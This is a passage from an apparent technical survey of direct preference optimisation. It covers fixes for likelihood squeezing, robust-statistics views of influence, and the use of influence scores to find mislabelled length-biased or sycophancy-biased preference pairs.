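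Ren and Sutherland address this by including the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning, so that they are no longer so unlikely when DPO begins. Before DPO, a model trained this way won 47% of comparisons with one trained the usual way, as judged by ChatGPT. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The risk is that the model first learns to imitate bad answers, which is hard to accept if those answers are harmful.

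### Weakening the rejected term

Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces p⁻ in the margin with the mixture λp⁻ + (1 − λ)q⁻, where q⁻ is the reference model's probability for the rejected response and λ lies between 0 and 1. Even if p⁻ goes to zero, the mixture doesn't fall below (1 − λ)q⁻. Lowering the rejected response's probability can therefore add at most −β log(1 − λ) to the margin, which is about 0.07 at β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. Any further gain has to come from raising the chosen response's probability.

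This gives the bound on the chosen response's probability, p⁺. The modified margin starts at zero. If the pair's loss never rises above its starting value, the margin never falls below zero, so p⁺ can't fall below (1 − λ) times its reference value. At λ = 0.5, the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability. The proof covers only a single pair. In a real dataset, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, and the bound isn't guaranteed for those pairs.

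The mixture changes the pair weight and also multiplies the rejected gradient by λp⁻ / (λp⁻ + (1 − λ)q⁻). At λ = 0.5, this factor starts at 0.5 and drops below 1% once log p⁻ has fallen by 5. The factor depends on how far log p⁻ has fallen since training began, so a response that was already extremely unlikely under the reference model still starts at 0.5.

Cho and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on UltraFeedback and tested how well they followed instructions using IFEval. Bounded-DPO scored higher than DPO at both sizes, with 27.2 against 25.3 at half a billion parameters and 74.3 against 72.7 at seven billion. They ran each configuration only once, and IFEval has 541 prompts, so sampling error alone is about two points. The gains are small enough that repeated runs could change the ranking.

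Gradient-Gated DPO uses the current probability of the rejected response instead. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected log-ratio in the margin by a gate,

g = σ(α(s − τ)),

where s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, τ is a threshold and α sets how sharply the gate closes. Backpropagation treats g as a constant. With their defaults of τ = 0.10 and α = 50, the gate is almost exactly 1 for a response with tokens at 0.9 and 0.08 for one with tokens at 0.05. Multiplied by the logit sums of 10 and 95, this gives about 10 and 7, so the gate removes the advantage of the unlikely response.

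The gate also keeps the gradient on the chosen response from shrinking as much when the rejected response becomes very unlikely. Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen response's log-probability hasn't changed and the rejected response's has fallen by 20. Without the gate, the margin is 2 and the pair weight is 0.12. With g = 0.1, the margin is 0.2 and the weight is 0.45, so the gradient on the chosen response is nearly four times as large.

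Mouiche and Bahi measured average changes in log-probability for a small model, Pythia-410M, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses.

| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −9.4 | −7.8 |
| Gradient-Gated DPO | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |

Under DPO, unrelated responses fell in likelihood as much as rejected ones, as expected from the squeezing account. IPO's squared loss prevented most of the damage without a gate. Ren and Sutherland's remedy, supervised fine-tuning on both responses, did not help the chosen response here (−12.2), so its benefit may depend on the setup. The severity of the problem also varies, since DPO lowered the chosen response by only 0.06 with LLaMA-7B on the same data.

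A second version of the gate takes s from the lowest tenth of token probabilities, with τ = 0.005. This version can't fall below 0.44, yet it raised the chosen response slightly more (+1.3), so near-total suppression of the rejected term seems unnecessary. The gated models won between 52% and 69% of comparisons with their ungated counterparts, but on only 30 prompts, so it is less clear whether users would notice a difference.

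### Strengthening the chosen term

A simpler fix adds α times the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response to the DPO loss (this α is unrelated to the gate's). The chosen response's gradient is then multiplied by βσ(−m) + α, while the rejected response's is still multiplied by βσ(−m). At β = 0.1 and α = 1, a common setting, the added term is 20 times as strong as the DPO term at the first step and about 84 times as strong at a margin of 2. In Cho and colleagues' plots of the loss, values of α up to 0.1 did not fix DPO's problem, and a value of 10 pulled the model far from the reference. If a pair's label is flipped, the added term keeps training the model to imitate the worse response.

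DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the margin only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. In Cho and colleagues' tests, it kept the chosen response's probability up and scored 26.5 on IFEval with the smaller model, between DPO and Bounded-DPO. Yuan and colleagues also saw the chosen log-probability rise under four methods that explicitly support it. But their analysis shows that a larger multiplier on the chosen gradient makes it easier for the rejected response's probability to rise too, which is undesirable if the aim is to stop a model from giving dangerous answers.

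AdaDPO sets the multipliers separately for each pair. Chen and colleagues multiply the chosen log-ratio by β · p⁺/p⁻ and the rejected one by β, which equalises the loss's derivatives with respect to the two probabilities. They treat p⁺/p⁻ as a constant during backpropagation. In their example with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02, the chosen multiplier becomes 5β. The ratio can be extremely large for whole responses, so the version they tested computes it from average per-token log-probabilities relative to the reference model. It also caps the ratio at 2, so the chosen response gets at most twice the rejected one's multiplier. When the model ranks the pair against its label, the ratio is below 1 and the chosen response gets the smaller multiplier.

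Chen and colleagues compared AdaDPO with DPO at 16 combinations of learning rate and β on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, AdaDPO had the higher win rate in 13 of the 16 after correcting for answer length and in 9 without the correction. Its best corrected win rate was 48.3%, against 46.4% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions, DPO scored slightly higher, 42.9% to 41.5%, but the difference was within the margin of error. The extra push on chosen responses may well help, but that doesn't show that equal derivatives by probability are the right target.

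### Length normalisation and clipping

Dividing each response's log-probability by its length, as SimPO does, corrects for large gradients caused by long responses. If a rejected response has 300 tokens and a chosen one has 100, all at probability 0.5, their logit sums are 150 and 50 before the division and 0.5 each after it. Yuan and colleagues point out that this helps when one side of the dataset is systematically longer. But it doesn't correct for unlikely tokens. If two responses have the same length, but one has tokens at probability 0.9 and the other at 0.05, their logit sums still differ by a factor of 9.5. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, the average log-probability per token of both chosen and rejected responses still fell under SimPO.

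Gradient clipping, as usually implemented, doesn't reduce a dominant pair's share of the update. Training code usually averages the gradients in a batch and shrinks the average if its norm exceeds a limit, which scales every pair's contribution equally. In the earlier example of 99 pairs with norm 1 and one with norm 50, the large pair has 34% of the total before and after clipping. Clipping each pair's gradient to norm 1 before averaging cuts the large pair's share to 1%. This limits how far one pair can move the parameters in a single step, but it requires computing every pair's gradient separately.

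Clipping a pair shrinks both halves of v together, so a chosen response that was losing probability keeps losing it, but more slowly. Mouiche and Bahi add that squeezing depends on where the probability lies and can happen without an unusually large gradient, so a clipping threshold can miss it.

Yuan and colleagues suggest normalising each response's gradient separately, so that the update follows g⁺/‖g⁺‖ − g⁻/‖g⁻‖. To first order, the chosen log-probability then never falls and the rejected one never rises. In the earlier example, with lengths 1 and 3 and a cosine of 0.5, the changes become +0.5 and −1.5 (times C). The length of the pair's gradient also can't exceed 2β. However, normalisation enlarges short gradients as well as shrinking long ones, so for the same multiplier, a response that the model already predicts almost perfectly has as much influence as a surprising one. Clipping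 each response's gradient separately would avoid this, but it would no longer guarantee the direction of both log-probability changes when the clipped lengths differ.

### Do chosen or rejected responses matter more?

All these remedies assume that the rejected response has too much influence. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines the result. They gave each prompt five responses, ranked from best to worst by a reward model, and used different combinations to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. These are the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores on UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs.

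| Quality of the varied response | Best response chosen, rejected varied | Worst response rejected, chosen varied |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 36.5 | – |
| Low | 34.5 | 25.8 |
| Medium | 34.2 | 26.7 |
| High | 33.6 | 30.9 |
| Best | – | 36.5 |

Changing the rejected response moved the score by 2.9 points, compared with 10.7 for changing the chosen one. In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses identical and widened the quality gap by swapping the rejected ones, which added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Improving the chosen responses at a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

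They also studied a case where the rejected responses come from the model in training. The log-probability gradient averages to exactly zero over a model's own samples, because probabilities always sum to one. At small β the pair weights are nearly equal, so the gradients from the rejected responses mostly cancel out and DPO comes close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen ones. In the experiment, this form of DPO scored 37.6 and plain fine-tuning scored 35.8. The gradients don't cancel in this way for a fixed set of responses that the model would rarely write.

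The two findings are compatible, since Pan and colleagues varied quality and the gradient analysis concerns probability. A rejected response can dominate an update because the model gives it a very low probability, whether it is mediocre or terrible, and replacing one with the other may then change little. One of their results suggests that the source of the rejected responses matters more than their quality. When they mixed in 10% of pairs whose rejected responses came from the model itself, the score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with high-quality chosen responses, though the score on a truthfulness test fell by about two points. With low-quality chosen responses, the gain was 1.9.

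That gain fits the squeezing account, in which rejected responses do less damage when the model is more likely to produce them. The coding result of Cai and colleagues fits it less well, because training improved with rejected programs from a much smaller model, which the trained model was presumably less likely to produce. A direct test would vary the probability of the rejected response while holding quality fixed, and neither study did this.

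## From one pair's weight to its effect on the trained model

A pair's gradient measures how strongly it pushes the parameters at one training step. Its effect on the trained model also depends on how quickly the loss on the other pairs rises as the parameters move in that direction. The influence function combines the two.

### Deriving the influence function

Let L(θ) be the average loss over n pairs, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it. At the minimum the gradient is zero, ∇L(θ̂) = 0. Now give one pair, with loss ℓ(θ), a small extra weight δ. The minimum moves to a new point θ(δ), where

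∇L(θ(δ)) + δ · ∇ℓ(θ(δ)) = 0.

Differentiate this with respect to δ and set δ to zero. The result is H · dθ/dδ + ∇ℓ(θ̂) = 0, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. Solving for the change in the parameters gives the influence function:

dθ/dδ = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂).

Removing a pair changes its weight by −1/n, so the parameters should move by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ. The predicted effect on another quantity, such as the margin of a test pair, is the inner product of this change with that quantity's gradient. The formula is decades old in statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into machine learning.

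A DPO pair has the gradient −βσ(−m)v, so extra weight on it moves the parameters by βσ(−m)H⁻¹v per unit of weight. The factor H⁻¹ shrinks movement in directions where the loss curves sharply and enlarges it where the loss is nearly flat, so two pairs with equal gradient norms can have very different effects.

Koh and Liang show how much H⁻¹ matters with a logistic regression that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left it out, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a test 7, but including it showed that many of those images were harmful. They also checked the full formula on a logistic regression for all ten digits. They retrained the model without each of the 500 images with the largest predicted influence in turn, and the changes in test loss closely matched the predictions.

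### One comparison, judged many times

Suppose labellers compare responses A and B 100 times, and A wins 90 times. Under Bradley–Terry the only parameter is the reward difference r, and the average loss is

L(r) = −0.9 log σ(r) − 0.1 log σ(−r).

The slope of the loss is σ(r) − 0.9, which is zero at r = ln 9 ≈ 2.197. The second derivative there is σ(r)σ(−r) = 0.09, which is the entire Hessian because there is only one parameter.

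A single defeat for A has a loss slope of 0.9, and a single win has a slope of −0.1. Dropping one defeat should therefore raise the estimate by 0.9 / (0.09 × 100) = 0.1, and dropping one win should lower it by 0.011. The exact changes are 0.105 and 0.011. Each defeat has nine times the weight of a win because the slopes of the ten defeats and ninety wins must sum to zero where the total loss is lowest. The arithmetic is the same whether the defeats are mistakes or honest minority judgements.

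| A's wins | Estimate of r | Weight of a defeat | Hessian | Predicted shift from dropping one defeat | True shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 2.197 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 990 of 1,000 | 4.595 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 998 of 1,000 | 6.213 | 0.998 | 0.0020 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 999 of 1,000 | 6.907 | 0.999 | 0.0010 | 1.0 | infinite |

With k defeats, the predicted shift is 1/k and the true shift is ln(k/(k − 1)). Neither depends on the number of wins, so collecting more labels that agree with the majority doesn't reduce the effect of a dissenting label.

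From the first row to the last, the weight of a defeat rises by 11% while the Hessian falls about ninetyfold. A bounded weight therefore does not guarantee a bounded effect, because the curvature that limits how far a pair can move the estimate approaches zero as the labels approach unanimity. In the last rows, the influence function also underestimates the effect of a defeat, because it extrapolates linearly from the curvature at the current estimate, while the loss gets flatter as the estimate moves away.

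The last shift raises the predicted chance that A wins only from 0.999 to 1, but it makes the reward margin infinite. DPO fits this margin, which sets how far the model moves from the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identified the same failure for unanimous labels.

A small penalty on large rewards keeps the estimate finite when the only defeat is dropped. Adding 0.005r² to the loss lowers the estimate for 999 wins in 1,000 from 6.9 to 3.3, and dropping the single defeat then changes it by only 0.023, close to the 0.022 predicted by influence. The penalty also biases other estimates toward zero. For 90 wins in 100, the estimate falls from 2.20 to 1.99.

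With IPO's squared loss and a target margin of 1, 999 wins in 1,000 comparisons give a fitted margin of 0.998, and dropping the one defeat raises it to 1. IPO's weight has no upper limit, but the loss has constant curvature, and the best margin for a single pair of responses always lies between −1 and 1. A bound on the weight therefore doesn't determine the size of the effect, which can be infinite even when the weight is bounded.

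### How strong preferences affect other predictions

Under Bradley–Terry, an unstable reward difference also affects comparisons that nobody labelled. Suppose the data compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C. The reward difference between A and C is the sum of the other two, so the odds multiply. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied how a small change in one known preference changes such a prediction. Writing p(AB) for the probability that A beats B, their result for Bradley–Terry simplifies to

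change in p(AC) per unit change in p(AB) = p(AC)(1 − p(AC)) / [p(AB)(1 − p(AB))].

The denominator is the Hessian from the previous example. It is close to zero when A almost always beats B, which makes the prediction for A against C very sensitive unless that prediction is close to 0 or 1.

In their example, A beats B with probability 0.99 and B beats C with probability 0.02. The odds are 99 and about 1/49, so A should beat C with probability 0.67, and the formula gives an amplification of about 22. Now suppose that two training runs learn slightly different values for A against B, 0.9999 and 0.9801. The first predicts that A beats C with probability 0.995, the second with probability 0.50. (The paper prints 0.96 for the first, but its own formula gives 0.995.)

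The effect of dropping one label depends as much on how many labels the 0.99 came from as on the value itself. If it came from 990 wins in 1,000, dropping one defeat moves the prediction for A against C from 0.67 to 0.69. If it came from 99 wins in 100, dropping the only defeat moves it to 1.

Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the amplification has no upper bound under Bradley–Terry or any other smooth model in which preference depends on a difference of scores. By their formula, if the two known probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the amplification would exceed 2 in about 7% of cases and 10 in about 0.3%. Large amplification is far more common in datasets with many near-unanimous comparisons.

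They also tested language models by using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions about which of three animals it prefers. The first animal beat the second in 99% of samples, and they varied how often the second beat the third from 0 to 100%, in steps of five points. Fairly small changes in the data moved the models from almost never choosing an animal to almost always choosing it. However, some of these swings happened outside the region where the theory predicts sensitivity. The steps were also too coarse to trace the predicted curve well, because Bradley–Terry predicts that the unseen preference for the first animal over the third climbs from 0 to 0.84 between the first two settings. The experiment is good evidence that DPO can respond abruptly to strong preferences, but weaker evidence that this formula explains why.

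Xu and Kankanhalli propose two remedies. The first is to collect rankings of three or more responses, because the probability of a whole ranking is less often sensitive under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. But given the same scores, both models make the same predictions for any two responses, so pairwise preferences remain just as sensitive to one another. Rankings would help mainly by supplying the missing comparison of A with C. The second remedy is to weaken the dominant preferences by penalising large rewards. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest keeping strong preferences when a model only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain and weakening them for general-purpose models.

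DPO's implicit rewards add up in the same way for responses to the same prompt. But if each prompt has only one pair, no such chain exists within a prompt. Any spillover then has to pass through the parameters that prompts share, which the formula doesn't cover.

### Bounded influence, redescending influence and breakdown

Robust statistics has a vocabulary for these effects, much of it due to the statistician Frank Hampel. His *Robust Estimation* (1973) describes the influence curve, which is the change in an estimate when a small share of data at some point x is mixed into the distribution, divided by that share as it shrinks to zero. This is the derivative from the start of the section, plotted as a function of x. Three of its properties matter here.

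- The greatest possible influence, which Hampel calls gross-error sensitivity, is the curve's largest absolute value. If it is finite, the estimator has bounded influence.
- The rejection point is the distance beyond which a data point has no influence at all.
- An estimator has redescending influence if the curve returns to zero for extreme points.

The influence curve describes how small amounts of bad data affect an estimate. For larger amounts, the breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can make the estimate completely unreliable. It is zero for the mean, since one bad value can move the mean anywhere, and one half for the median. A trimmed mean that deletes the top and bottom 10% of the data has a breakdown point of 10%.

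Three classic estimators use different losses for the residual u, the gap between a data point and the fit. Least squares uses u²/2, whose slope is u. Peter Huber's loss has the same slope up to a threshold and a constant slope beyond it. John Tukey's biweight has slope u(1 − u²/c²)² up to a cutoff c and zero beyond it. *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (Loh, 2015) also discusses the Cauchy loss, whose slope, u/(1 + u²/c²), falls towards zero but never reaches it. The table gives the slopes for typical settings.

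| Loss | u = 1 | u = 2 | u = 5 | u = 10 | Largest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | none |
| Huber, threshold 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tukey, c = 5 | 0.92 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.43 |
| Cauchy, c = 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

Hampel illustrates the difference with ten measurements from 1905 of how much more sleep patients got from one drug than from another. Nine of them lie between 0 and 2.4 hours, and one is 4.6. The mean, which is the least-squares estimate, is 1.58, but it falls to 1.24 without the outlier. The median is 1.30. A Huber-type estimator, which limits the outlier's influence, gives 1.38, and a redescending one, which nearly ignores the outlier, gives 1.29.

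Ignoring extreme points makes the loss harder to minimize. Loh notes that a redescending loss is never convex, so it can have several minima, some of which may be bad estimates. Loh therefore fits a convex loss such as Huber's first and starts the redescending fit from the result.

DPO's loss resembles Huber's on the side where the model contradicts the label, since its weight levels off there. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO's influence is bounded but does not redescend: for an ever more extreme label flip, it approaches a constant other than zero. They class IPO's influence as unbounded. Their analysis holds the clean optimum and its Hessian fixed while the flipped pair becomes more extreme. The example with 999 wins varied the Hessian instead. Both results can hold, because each trained model sets a finite limit for a vector of a given length, and that limit grows as the model's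 fit gets flatter. (Loh would not call the Cauchy loss redescending, since it never quite rejects a point, but by Fujisawa and colleagues' definition its influence does redescend.)

A ranking can be fragile even when no single preference label has much influence, so it helps to also count how many flipped labels would reverse it. If A beats B in 52 of 100 comparisons, removing one of A's losses changes the estimated reward difference by only about 0.02, yet flipping three of A's wins makes B the winner. If A wins 90, removing one loss changes the estimate five times as much, but reversing the ranking takes 41 flips.

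### Leverage: when the vector is unusual

In regression, a data point's influence is its residual multiplied by its leverage, which Hampel called "influence of position". Hampel gives the example of fitting a line to astronomical observations, one of which dates from antiquity. That observation is so much older than the others that it can determine the line's slope almost by itself. Limiting the derivative of the loss doesn't solve this, because the observation's position still multiplies that derivative.

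In DPO, the pair weight corresponds to the residual and v to the position, so a pair with a long or odd response can have high leverage whatever its label. Extending the first example shows how much such a pair can distort the estimate. Let θ be the model's only parameter, with β = 1, and let the 90 wins have margin θ and the 10 defeats margin −θ. The estimate of θ is again 2.197. Suppose we now add one mislabelled pair whose vector v is 50 times as long, so its margin is −50θ.

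The estimate falls by 2.17, to 0.026. One pair in 101, with a weight that cannot exceed 1, has cancelled almost all of the effect of the other hundred. The influence function correctly predicts a fall but overstates its size, at 5.6, more than twice the true value. It assumes that the pair keeps its full weight, but the weight drops to 0.79 as the fit moves towards the pair.

That movement also makes the responsible pair hard to find by sorting on margin after training. The pair would have had a margin of −110 under the original fit, but under the new one its margin is about −1.3, a mild disagreement that would look unremarkable in most DPO runs. Its gradient norm still stands out, at about 39 compared with about 0.5 for every other pair.

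Loh describes two standard ways to limit leverage in regression. Mallows weights shrink the contribution of every point in an unusual position, even if its residual is small. Schweppe's method reduces a point's contribution only when its residual is large relative to its leverage. In its simplest form, with Huber's slope, Schweppe's method is the same as clipping each data point's gradient to a fixed length. In the example, clipping each pair's gradient to length 1 leaves the estimate at 2.09. Clipping limits only the gradient, so H⁻¹ can still turn a short gradient into a large effect where the loss is nearly flat.

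A pair's high leverage doesn't show whether its label is wrong. Hampel notes that the ancient observation may be physically impossible or may be the most valuable point in the dataset. Likewise, an odd pair may be a formatting accident or the only example of a rare and important kind of request. Proofs of robustness often rely on assumptions that rule out extreme leverage. For instance, Fujisawa and colleagues assume a fixed limit on the length of the log-probability gradients when they prove that the influence of their loss, Hölder-DPO, redescends.

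### Which assumptions fail for neural networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has one minimum, that the Hessian there is invertible, and that training has reached that minimum. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that large networks usually violate all three assumptions. They have many equally good optima, and developers stop training at a point that is not an optimum. The Hessian can then have negative or zero eigenvalues, and a zero eigenvalue makes the formula undefined. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains that the parameters have no unique response to extra weight on an example in the flat directions, where the eigenvalues are zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice.

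If a network is flexible enough to rank every training pair as labelled, the DPO loss often has no finite minimum, as also happens when the labels are unanimous. The trained model then depends on when training stops.

The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant λ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian before inverting it. This makes the calculation possible but changes the answer. In the one-parameter example with 999 wins in 1,000, λ = 0.01 cuts the predicted effect of dropping the single defeat from 1.0 to 0.09. With the same λ, the prediction for one of the ten defeats in 100 is also 0.09. The two labels get the same score, although dropping the single defeat sends the estimate to infinity and dropping one of the ten moves it by only 0.105.

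Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured why influence estimates for neural networks disagree with retraining. They split the disagreement into five parts:

1. Retraining usually starts from random parameters, while the influence function describes changes near the trained ones.
2. Damping keeps the predicted parameters close to their current values.
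3. A model that has not converged would change with further training even if nobody removed any data.
4. The formula extrapolates in a straight line.
5. Software solves the equation involving H only approximately.

Across tasks that included image classification and language modelling, the first three accounted for most of the gap. For most networks, the last two were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions instead accurately estimate how the trained model would change if it had to fit one example less well while its parameters and other predictions stayed close to their current values.

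Koh and Liang got an apparently more favourable result when they tested influence functions on a small convolutional network, partly because they restarted training from the already trained parameters after removing each image. This eliminates the first source of disagreement, which remains when a developer deletes suspect preference pairs and trains again from the reference model.

The local question is still useful for an audit. Bae and colleagues argue that answering it can identify influential or mislabelled examples, as retraining can, while leaving out the irrelevant effect of training for longer. But a high score shows only that the current model is sensitive to a pair. It doesn't predict the result of retraining without that pair, especially when few other labels constrain the same direction.

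## Estimating influence scores for large models

Nobody can compute the inverse Hessian of a large language model. With a billion parameters, the Hessian alone has 10¹⁸ entries. Practical methods replace the inverse with an approximation and otherwise follow the same five steps:

1. Choose a validation set of pairs with trusted labels, and compute the average gradient of its loss, g_val.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss on each training pair.
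3. Choose an approximation to H⁻¹.
4. Compute the score g_val · H⁻¹g for every training pair.
5. Rank the pairs by score, and read those at both ends.

Extra weight on a pair moves the parameters along −H⁻¹g, so a pair with a positive score lowers the validation loss ("helpful") and one with a negative score raises it ("harmful"). The terms describe only this effect, so they depend on the choice of validation set. A pair that favours a long answer will look harmful if the validation set favours short answers and helpful if it favours long ones, whether or not the pair's label is right.

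Papers differ on the sign of the influence score. Zhang and colleagues use the sign above, while Min and colleagues put a minus in front, so their positive scores mark harmful pairs. Filtering with the wrong sign removes the most helpful pairs instead of the most harmful ones. One can check the sign by scoring a validation pair against its own gradient, since the pair must then come out as helpful with any positive-definite approximation to the Hessian.

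For DPO, the score expands to

β² · σ(−m) · (v_val · H⁻¹v),

where v_val is the average of σ(−m)v over the validation pairs. Swapping a training pair's labels reverses the sign of its score. A pair that the model has already learned scores close to zero, however well it matches the validation set, because its weight is small. The validation pairs have weights too, and those that the model ranks wrongly count most. A few mislabelled validation pairs can therefore distort the score of every training pair.

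### Approximating the Hessian and storing the gradients

| Approximation | What replaces H⁻¹ | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (gradient similarity) | Nothing, so the score is g_val · g | One gradient per pair |
| DataInf | An average of inverses, one per training pair | Dot products between gradients |
| Conjugate gradient | A step-by-step solution of (H + λI)x = g_val | Many products of H with a vector |
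| K-FAC | Two small matrices for each layer | Another pass over the training data |

DataInf, which Kwon and colleagues published in 2024, starts by approximating the Hessian with the average of ggᵀ over the training pairs, plus damping λ. Inverting that average is hard, but inverting ggᵀ + λI for a single pair is easy. DataInf therefore averages the easy inverses:

H⁻¹ ≈ (1/λ) · average of [I − ggᵀ / (λ + ‖g‖²)].

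DataInf averages inverses instead of inverting the average, which generally gives a different result. In the earlier example with 90 wins in 100 comparisons and λ = 0.01, the correct damped inverse is 1/(0.09 + 0.01) = 10, but DataInf gives 45. With one parameter, this error only rescales the scores, but with many it can change their ranking, because DataInf can correct for very little curvature. The eigenvalues of the matrix it subtracts from I add up to less than 1, so it can halve the movement in at most one direction (or one per layer, if the software treats layers separately), while the true inverse may shrink movement in thousands of directions.

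Storage is the other obstacle. Min and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. Even so, each pair's gradient had 42 million entries and took 160 MB, or 15.6 TB for 100,000 pairs. They shuffled the entries in a fixed random order, multiplied each by a fixed random sign and summed them within 65,536 equal-sized bins, which cut each gradient to 256 KB. This compression roughly preserves dot products, because the extra terms created by combining different entries in a bin have random signs and tend to cancel. The typical error is about 1/256 of the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the ranking of pairs with nearly equal scores is unreliable.

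Compressing 100,000 gradients took 11.1 hours, and computing the scores then took 92 seconds. Ordinary DataInf took 28.8 hours because it could not store the gradients and had to compute them twice. The two versions detected planted errors about equally well.

### Finding biased labels

Min and colleagues tested the method on the flipped labels described earlier, which made up 6.56% of 15,000 pairs for length bias and 4.17% for sycophancy (flattery or agreement with the user). They used 2,629 validation pairs in which the chosen response was the shorter one to find the length flips, and 171 in which it was the less sycophantic one to find the sycophancy flips. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a flipped pair ranks as more harmful than an unflipped one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

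| Detector | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty (entropy) | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance to the nearest validation pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the validation average | 0.576 | 0.560 |

Ranking by confidence amounts to sorting by pair weight. It probably did poorly because the flips were all biased in the same direction and the model had trained on them for four epochs, so it no longer had low confidence in the flipped labels. At equal false alarm rates, the influence score also caught 5.3% more of the length flips and 14.8% more of the sycophancy flips than GPT-4o given a few examples.

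None of these detectors used response length itself. If the training pairs resembled the validation pairs, a rule that flagged every pair with a longer chosen response would have an AUC of about 0.69. The influence score's AUC was higher, but ranking pairs by the difference in length might have come closer to it.

The choice of validation set mattered far more than its size. When Min and colleagues used pairs in which the longer response was better, the AUC fell to 0.202. Reversing that ranking would give 0.798, so the scores were still informative but had the opposite meaning. Replacing the validation set with 145 short-answer pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, gave 0.620. By contrast, about 50 well-matched pairs were enough for length bias and 100 for sycophancy.

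Even with an AUC of 0.8, the detector had to flag many extra pairs. When set to catch 80% of the length flips, it also flagged 34% of the other pairs. A reviewer would have to check about 5,500 pairs in this dataset to find 790 flips. That is a rate of 14%, about twice that of a random sample.

The top-ranked pairs are mislabelled much more often than random pairs. Four annotators, two of them authors, judged the 100 pairs that the length-bias test ranked as most harmful in the original data, which had no planted flips. Without seeing the original labels, they found 47 pairs mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied, compared with 13 mislabelled in a random 100. For the sycophancy test, 55 of the top 100 pairs were mislabelled, compared with 33 in a random sample. These rates justify sending the flagged pairs to a reviewer, but not deleting or flipping them automatically.

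Min and colleagues also tried flipping the labels of the most harmful pairs and retraining. The table shows the reward model's accuracy on the two kinds of validation pair.

| Training labels | Shorter response better | Longer response better |
|---|---|---|
| With planted length flips | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| 6.56% most harmful relabelled | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| 9.84% most harmful relabelled | 64.1% | 38.1% |
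| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% |

When the researchers relabelled as many pairs as they had flipped, they roughly restored the original model's behaviour. Relabelling more made the model favour short answers more than the original did, although the researchers suggest that some of the extra changes removed bias already in the data. The absolute accuracies are odd, because even the model trained on the original labels is right only 49% of the time when the two sets are weighted by size. Either that model had learned almost nothing about quality or the published figures contain an error.

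Influence scores can also help a labeller agree more closely with an expert. In a simulation with 8,218 HelpSteer2 pairs, an expert and a non-expert scored responses on the same four qualities but weighted them differently. Min and colleagues used influence scores and 432 expert labels to separate the non-expert's helpful pairs from the harmful ones, then used that split to fit new weights for the non-expert. The non-expert's agreement with the expert was initially 73% and rose by 15.8%. In the simulation, both labellers judged each quality the same way, but real labellers would also differ in those judgements.

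### Why the most helpful pairs can overfit

Zhang and colleagues found that training on the pairs with the highest scores did not work best, so the scores are not a complete guide to a pair's value. They trained two small models with DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and scored each training pair against 3,000 validation pairs, using the identity matrix in place of the Hessian. They then split the training pairs into thirds by score, continued training on each third separately, and tested the results on 300 other pairs.

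- On the lowest third, the test loss rose and the average test margin fell below zero.
- On the middle third, the test loss fell steadily and the margin grew.
- On the highest third, the test loss fell at first and then rose, while the average margin kept growing.

A negative margin suggests that many pairs in the lowest third trained the model toward the opposite of the test labels. Zhang and colleagues call these pairs uninformative, but uninformative pairs would have left the margin roughly unchanged.

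The average margin and the average loss can rise together, as they did for the highest third, even though a larger margin means a lower loss on any single pair. Suppose four test pairs all have margin 1, for an average loss of 0.31. If training moves one of them to 9 and the other three to −1, the average margin rises to 1.5 and the average loss to 0.98. Raising a margin that is already large barely reduces the logistic loss, so the improvement on one pair doesn't offset the higher losses on the other three. According to Zhang and colleagues, the high-influence pairs had this effect, raising a few margins while lowering many others.

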